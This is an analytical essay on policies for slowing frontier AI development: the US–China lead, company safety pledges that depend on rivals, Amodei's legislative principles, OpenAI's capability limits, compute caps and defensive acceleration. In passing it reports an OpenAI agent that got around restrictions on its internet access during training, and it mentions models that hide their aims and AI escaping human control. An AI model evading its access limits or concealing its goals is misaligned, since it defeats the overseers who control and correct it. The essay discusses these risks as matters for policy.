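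Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, responds to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects complete determinism and argues that people can still influence which technologies come first. That order may matter more for AI safety than when each technology arrives, since a reliable way to control AI is most useful if it exists before the systems it is meant to control.

### How much delay the American lead allows

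Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He proposes that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, and his plan for cooperation with China includes continued controls on exports of advanced chips.

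The race model supports part of this reasoning, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But American companies also compete with one another, and one that stopped alone could lose its position to a domestic rival well before any Chinese company caught up. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and accepts that some of these agreements would face legal obstacles and need government support.

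ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more. If China kept its present pace, it would catch up once the United States' total delay equaled its lead, however that delay was spread out. With a lead of six and a half months, the United States could stop completely for that long before China caught up, or it could work at half speed for 13 months and make six and a half months of progress.

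Six and a half months is less time than most plans need. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, Bostrom's late pause often lasts 1.3 years, and Lifland wants many years. Even if safety work halved launch risk every year and a half, the risk would fall only from 20 to about 16 percent in that time.

The AI Futures Project considers the lead far too short for the United States to slow down alone, so it would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland thinks an immediate pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. But the lead would shrink during the talks. If they failed after four months, the United States would resume with a lead of two and a half months instead of six and a half. By the formula for a race with full information, it could then take about three fifths fewer precautions. Lifland can accept this because he thinks even the whole lead would provide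 far too little safety. Someone who expects a few months of careful work to remove most of the danger should be more reluctant to risk losing those months.

The lead may allow more delay than this, because Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. Chinese developers can train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and copy techniques that American companies have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would probably reduce the lead but not eliminate it.

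Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks that measuring the American advantage in months understates it. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and he expects this to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If the American total were split equally among five companies, each would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China.

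Such advantages can shrink. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment for Washington*, Anthropic's policy paper partly attributes the small gap between the two countries' models to smuggled chips and Chinese access to computing power in foreign data centres. Anthropic also insists there that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI.

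Qian doubts that any lead would make Americans comfortable with slowing down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Tests over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, but people still describe China as catching up. They point to its energy supply or its factories, many of which Qian considers irrelevant to the most advanced AI. A policy of getting ahead before slowing down will never result in a slowdown if the required lead keeps growing.

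In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

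In the race model, this is a dispute about e. Someone who considers a Chinese success almost as bad as a disaster will accept far more risk to prevent it than someone who thinks an aligned Chinese system would still cure diseases and leave people reasonably free. Fear of domination is a serious reason to care who wins, but it justifies much less risk if the likely alternative is a somewhat worse future rather than a permanent dictatorship.

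### The response in Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow down. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he believes "whoever wins AI wins". According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. He objects more to losing speed than to oversight itself, since the White House later backed an accord that, according to Amodei, recommends outside evaluation across the industry.

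China also objected to Amodei's proposal, calling it fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. His essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Beijing was rejecting Amodei's description of China, which does not establish whether it would refuse a mutual limit. It has an obvious reason to be suspicious of an American proposal that both countries slow down while export controls hold China back.

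Grace suggested in 2022 that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from slowing down, China could offer a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to accept. Acceptance is less likely now because Trump wants to win the race as well as avoid losing it.

The United States and China have agreed on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September 2026, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would not limit either country's pace. Accurate warnings might also build some of the trust a larger agreement would need. They might change how dangerous each government thinks AI is, which in Grace's game can lead players to wait instead of race. But if the reports reveal how capable a system is, they could encourage the other side to hurry.

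### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have made some of their safety commitments conditional on what competitors do. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

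Such conditions exist because a company that stops while others continue may lose customers, investors and researchers without making the world safer. Stopping also puts a company further behind as AI takes over more of the research. A month's pause today lets rivals gain about a month. If a rival's systems could do all its research, 80,000 Hours expects the same pause to let that rival gain several months, because thousands of copies would be working around the clock.

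OpenAI's condition depends on what others release, so one careless company can weaken the standards of the rest. If each of five companies had an independent 10 percent chance a year of abandoning its safeguards, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did so within a year. Anthropic's condition depends on how close its rivals are. If every company followed it and the top two were tied, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their systems became.

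Conditional promises can still support restraint if companies also commit to strengthen their safeguards when rivals do, and if outsiders can check that they have. Without such checks, a company may relax its standards because of a rumour about a competitor.

Companies sometimes slow down on their own. After OpenAI found that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The pause shows that a company can delay for weeks under competition, but it is weak evidence that one would delay for a year.

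Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the industry, and that leading also speeds up the industry. In the terms of the race model, a practice that attracts staff or customers raises a team's score instead of lowering it. This works for precautions that outsiders value and can see, but a long delay to look for hidden faults offers customers much less.

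### How a pause could backfire among rivals

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some concern a pause that comes too early or builds an overhang. Five others depend on rivals, secrecy, military work or enforcement, and an international agreement would not affect all five in the same way.

| Possible backfire | Effect of an international agreement |
|---|---|
| Work moves underground, to less careful developers or to less cooperative countries | Prevents much of this among members, but not in countries that stay out |
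| An exemption for national security moves work from civilian companies to the military | Helps only if it also covers military programmes |
| The campaign for a pause convinces governments that AI is strategically vital, and they compete harder | Can calm this competition once it is in force, but not while talks are failing |
| Members cheat in secret, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict | Creates this danger, which inspections can reduce |
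| Enforcing the pause requires a powerful control apparatus, and the future becomes more totalitarian | May spread the apparatus to more countries, though joint control could limit its use |

An agreement deals best with the problem Amodei raises most often, a rival that continues while others stop. It would have to include every country close to the frontier. If only the United States and its allies paused, China could continue. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the two leading competitors and make it easier to put pressure on other countries.

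The military exemption is harder to remove because governments are least willing to open their military programmes to inspection. But an agreement that left those programmes out could make AI more dangerous. Bostrom expects this to lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. It would also raise the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. A country that suspected a secret military project would have the same reason to race as before, and would know less about how far behind it was.

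A country's chance of cheating undetected depends on how long its secret project takes. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding a project in any given year, one that needed two years would escape detection a quarter of the time, and one that needed five years would escape about 3 percent of the time. Anything that slows secret work, such as limited access to chips, therefore makes it more likely to be caught. Inspectors would also have to avoid false alarms, because a false accusation could end the agreement or start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

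Better enforcement of an agreement to slow AI development can also give officials more power over people who aren't breaking it. Training the most advanced models now takes an enormous number of specialised chips in large data centres, so inspectors could watch a fairly small number of buildings and leave most people alone. If better algorithms later let smaller groups build dangerous systems, the same agreement would need to cover many more people and machines. A pause of a few years could therefore need much less intrusive enforcement than a permanent ban.

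## Ways of slowing down, and how much time each buys

A government that wants to slow AI development has to decide what to restrict, when the restriction applies and who checks that companies obey it. The table compares the main measures that people have proposed or tried.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What it stops | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | A law or treaty takes effect | Training, and sometimes research, that could lead to superintelligence | Governments, with inspectors if there is a treaty | Countries stay out or cheat, or nobody can say which systems count |
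| Cap on computing power for AI research | A company reaches its limit | Further experiments and training runs | Auditors who track chips and their use | Better algorithms do more with the same chips, or companies disguise research as customer service |
| Waiting period | A company finishes training a much more capable model | Use of that model to improve later ones | A government agency or evaluators inside the company | Companies relabel capability research as safety work |
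| Capability threshold | A model reaches a set level of ability | Further training or use until safeguards catch up | A government agency or licensed testers | Tests miss hidden dangers, or officials judge badly |
| Voluntary delay | A company decides to wait | Whatever the company chooses | The company itself | Rivals continue, and outsiders cannot check |

### Bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement was only a few lines long and left open how much agreement would be enough and how to recognise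 a system about to become superintelligent.

Casar and Sanders want a permanent ban instead. Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control." Regulators would struggle to apply this test, since nobody can measure how controllable a system will be before a company has trained it. A workable law would need to use something inspectors can measure earlier, such as computing power.

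A draft international agreement from November 2025, which starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 computing operations. That is about a twentieth of what researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Members would track AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. They would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the computing power they still had. People could keep using existing AI applications. The drafters believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they think new methods could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist.

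*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to chips. It would combine limits built into the hardware with licences and records of where chips go.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a milder version. According to Semafor's *View*, the United States and China would pause the most advanced research for a couple of years while people built more data centres and put existing AI to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that in the years after that, a project that broke the rules might reach superintelligence within a week. Companies could keep researching algorithms as long as they published them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Chips and forbidden algorithms would therefore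 both accumulate, and the project could use all of them at once.

The overhang would threaten the agreement while it was still in force, and the threat would grow as more companies and countries acquired enough chips. If five projects were able to break out in secret and each had a 2 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tried that year would be about 10 percent. With 20 such projects, it would be 33 percent.

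### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's plan of 12 September 2026 has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps could come in a different order, but the second and third depend on the evaluators to check whether promises to slow down are kept.

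On 30 November Amodei turned to legislation and outlined five principles for an American law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or start using one internally. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
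3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Models may not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three principles mainly provide information, apart from the power to block. The fourth and fifth would slow development directly.

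Lifland supports the first three. Mowshowitz does too, but he doubts that they would restrain an uncooperative company, which could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He says Anthropic wrote a safety framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, that is separate from the policy it actually follows. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

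Amodei would let American states pass stricter rules than the federal ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would also remain liable for harm they cause, even if they had followed the new rules. If the rules turned out to be too weak, a company could not defend a careless decision by pointing to a test it had passed. But liability cannot deter companies from risking human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue them.

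Amodei also asked Congress to tighten controls on chips. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists the three bills he supports: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

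Altman and Brockman go further than most safety rules because they would hold back some systems even if alignment had succeeded. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Under Amodei's fifth principle, by contrast, a company could proceed once it had made its system safe enough.

Their second principle is closer to Amodei's. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. To locate the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, along with other evaluations. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i in a text of N words, its perplexity is

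exp(−(1/N)·Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better prediction lowers the number.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is an odd basis for limiting how far AI may exceed people. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predict the next piece of text better than humans do, although those models were far less capable than people at most other tasks. Perplexity can help rank models, but it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged further problems. Scores are hard to compare between companies, and they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's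 figures, which come from its internal code.

Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They describe standards that developers would share, while Amodei wants a law. Diario TI says Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability. The two proposals could therefore work together if a government adopted and enforced that measure.

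In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and co-founder Ilya Sutskever had raised the possibility of a different limit, an agreement to cap the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by an international organisation. A yearly cap would give society a predictable amount of time to adapt, whereas a threshold adds no time if companies have their safeguards ready and years if they do not.

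### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each new model speeds up work on the next. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Companies could still sell a new model during the wait, and older models could still help with research.

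Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

A wait delays the later milestone more because it applies again to each new generation of models, and because it holds research back more when models improve quickly. Suppose the help that AI gives to research doubles every year. A company that had to wait 75 days before using each new model would be working with help about 13 percent less valuable than its newest model could give. If the help doubled every three months, the loss would be about 43 percent. With a 14-day wait, the losses would be about 3 and 10 percent. A brake on AI progress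 should work this way, slowing research little at first and more as progress speeds up.

The estimates make generous assumptions, including that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by giving its researchers many small model upgrades. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so the real delay could be much shorter or longer.

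The modellers also want an immediate pause, so they might be inclined to find milder measures inadequate. But their assumptions probably make the waiting period look more effective than it would be, and they support it as a good first step, though they think it should be longer. By contrast, they estimated a gain of only two or three days from Anthropic's six-week training delay.

Two months is a small gain by most standards. If safety work halved launch risk every year and a half, two extra months would lower a risk of 20 percent to about 18.5 percent. A longer wait would lower it further. Amodei would let an agency extend the wait, so whether the agency did so may matter more than the first 60 to 90 days.

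### Caps on computing power

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap would cover experiments, AI systems that work as researchers, and the final training of new models. Companies could still use other chips to serve customers.

A LessWrong post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, estimates that cutting all three uses of compute by 90 percent would make takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds itself up, about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A takeoff that would otherwise last one year would last about six.

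Speed falls by less than the full factor of ten because researchers would still find better algorithms, which would let them do more with the remaining chips. If the same relationship held for smaller cuts, speed would be proportional to C^0.78, where C is the computing power available for research. Halving C would then slow progress by a factor of about 1.7. An 18 percent cut would lengthen a 12-month wait for some milestone to 14 months, the same two months that the longer waiting period is supposed to gain. This comparison is rough because the post's estimate applies to a much deeper cut.

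*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models slower growth in computing power rather than a cut. Time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon would otherwise double every four months, this slowdown would mean AI takes about 35 months, instead of 17, to progress from day-long tasks to tasks that take a working month.

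This result assumes that algorithmic progress comes only from experiments, which need chips. The model therefore excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could keep improving software ever faster on the same hardware. If they could, limiting growth in computing power would buy much less time. A deep cut in computing power would still help, because it would also reduce the number of these systems a company could run.

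*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a cap on all research computing, with a progressive tax below it. The cap would guard against dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax would slow harms that grow more gradually. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. Governments could adjust all three as evidence came in, more easily than they could adjust a complete pause.

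To enforce the limit, auditors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments at night. The limit might also have to fall over time, because better algorithms would let companies achieve more within it.

### Measuring chips or judging safety

Amodei's fifth principle would tie the pace of AI development to safety. The AI Futures Project disagrees with this more than with any other part of his legislative plan, though it accepts that a well-run version would be ideal. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that such a version would give companies a reason to cooperate on safer algorithms, even ones that needed ten times as much computing power. Companies could also advance when they had strong evidence of safety, which would leave more time to use capable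 AI for safety research. A cap on computing power offers no such reward, since it slows careful and careless companies equally.

The project objects that nobody can yet measure risk well enough. Officials would have to make subjective judgements about each model, so a malicious or incompetent government could do a great deal of damage by approving a dangerous system or blocking a safe one that belonged to a political opponent. A limit on chips leaves officials less to decide. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

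Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. That might help against political abuse, but it would not help officials detect a model that was hiding its aims. Caps and thresholds also protect against different mistakes. A cap provides more time even if every safety test is wrong, but a company could still eventually train something dangerous. A threshold can prevent that, but only if the tests work.

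The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster innovation, proposes a threshold with a milder consequence. It would first identify the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to be dangerous. If companies crossed a threshold for one of these, the government would encourage them to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI to more users, making the automation safer or making society more resilient. The policy would be easier to accept because companies could keep earning money from their data centres, but it would also be easier to evade if the incentives were weaker than the rewards of winning the race.

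### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work during the year, but they stopped different things. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August for some of the training that prepares models for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused more broadly. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this came after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September.

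OpenAI says the September pause stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models and hurt its competitive position. Its November post does not include how long the pause lasted or any measure of what it achieved. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, the company had also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that engineers could work on protecting its systems.

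Anthropic has delayed both releases and training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's claim that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. It then moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei says no security incident caused this delay, and that the delay will continue if progress is inadequate by January. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some new models until it can detect misuse better.

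The companies have reported what they did with the time, but not how much safer their models became. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes probably make theft harder, but they don't show whether the next model will be better aligned.

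Outsiders cannot easily check the delays. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did move something on its schedule, because the company had already mentioned the training delay to investors in October, before its shares went on sale, and a false claim would have carried legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had enough access.

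Companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released new models in September and November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. These releases suggest that a few weeks of restraint at one company do little to change the industry's pace. They don't show that the delays had no effect, since a company can release finished models while it postpones the next one.

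The companies could do more together, but American competition law is an obstacle. A court may see an agreement to slow development as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such agreements raise serious problems under the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but the exemption would have to be narrow enough that companies could not use it to fix prices or exclude rivals.

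Some campaigners think a company should stop developing advanced AI even if no other company does. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes making this demand the main strategy. He fears that careful companies and employees would leave the field, which would make things worse if no global pause followed. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who help build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. He also thinks researchers clearly raise public awareness when they resign and explain why. The two writers disagree partly about how likely a global pause is, since Alexander thinks people will probably have to manage without one.

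### Who would hold the brakes, and what a delay would cost

Critics of Amodei's plan often suspect that it would benefit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating frontier developers would let established companies write the rules and keep others out, because those companies can afford large legal teams. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

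The first complaint is only partly right. Most start-ups do not train frontier models and would escape most of the duties, but a new company that tried to catch up would face costs that Anthropic did not face when it was small. The complaint about officials applies to every measure that depends on their judgement.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set a related condition that no new policy must create a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They would begin with measures that are useful even if AI research is never fully automated, such as better information for the government and technology for verifying agreements.

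Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. One possible drawback is delayed medical progress, and the participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss how much an 18-month pause might set back cancer cures. The delay depends on what is paused. For example, Amodei's waiting period would let hospitals use a new model on its first day and would delay only the models that come after it.

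Even a short delay could matter if those later models saved many lives. If superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a two-month delay would lead to about 10 million more deaths. That is about 0.13 percent of the people now alive, so the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced launch risk by more than 0.13 percentage points. In the earlier example, a two-month delay reduced the risk by about 1.5 points.

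Some people also support pacing because they want AI to advance quickly in the long run. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI could produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, and see this as a reason to prepare better measures now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group is not against growth, but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy that growth. This argument should appeal to accelerationists who think a serious accident is likely, but less to those who expect temporary restrictions to become permanent.

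### Speeding up defence instead

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, as an alternative to slowing everything down. Society would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better air filtration and vaccines against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. He prefers defences that do not depend on a central authority, because a government with enough power to protect everyone could also oppress them.

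Defensive technology would lower the background hazard and give people more time to work on alignment, without requiring any company to stop training. It would also limit the harm from weaker AI systems that criminals misuse or that escape control.

The approach is weaker against superintelligence itself. Secure software might slow down a hostile system, but one much more intelligent than its opponents could look for attacks that nobody had prepared for. Defences also have to be ready before an attack. If AI speeds up the design of biological weapons and vaccines equally, an attacker may still need only weeks, while a vaccine takes months to produce and deliver.

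Buterin accepted in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) that defence might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that proved too weak, preparing a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from three international bodies. Each authorisation would cover every chip, so no country could keep its own running while it shut down everyone else's.

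If a 90 percent cut made progress six times slower, a two-year soft pause would allow about four months of normal progress and so gain about 20 months. That is far more than any of the waiting periods would gain, and officials would not have to judge each model. But the cut would take away most of the computing power that runs existing AI services, including those that hospitals and defenders against cyberattacks might need during the pause.
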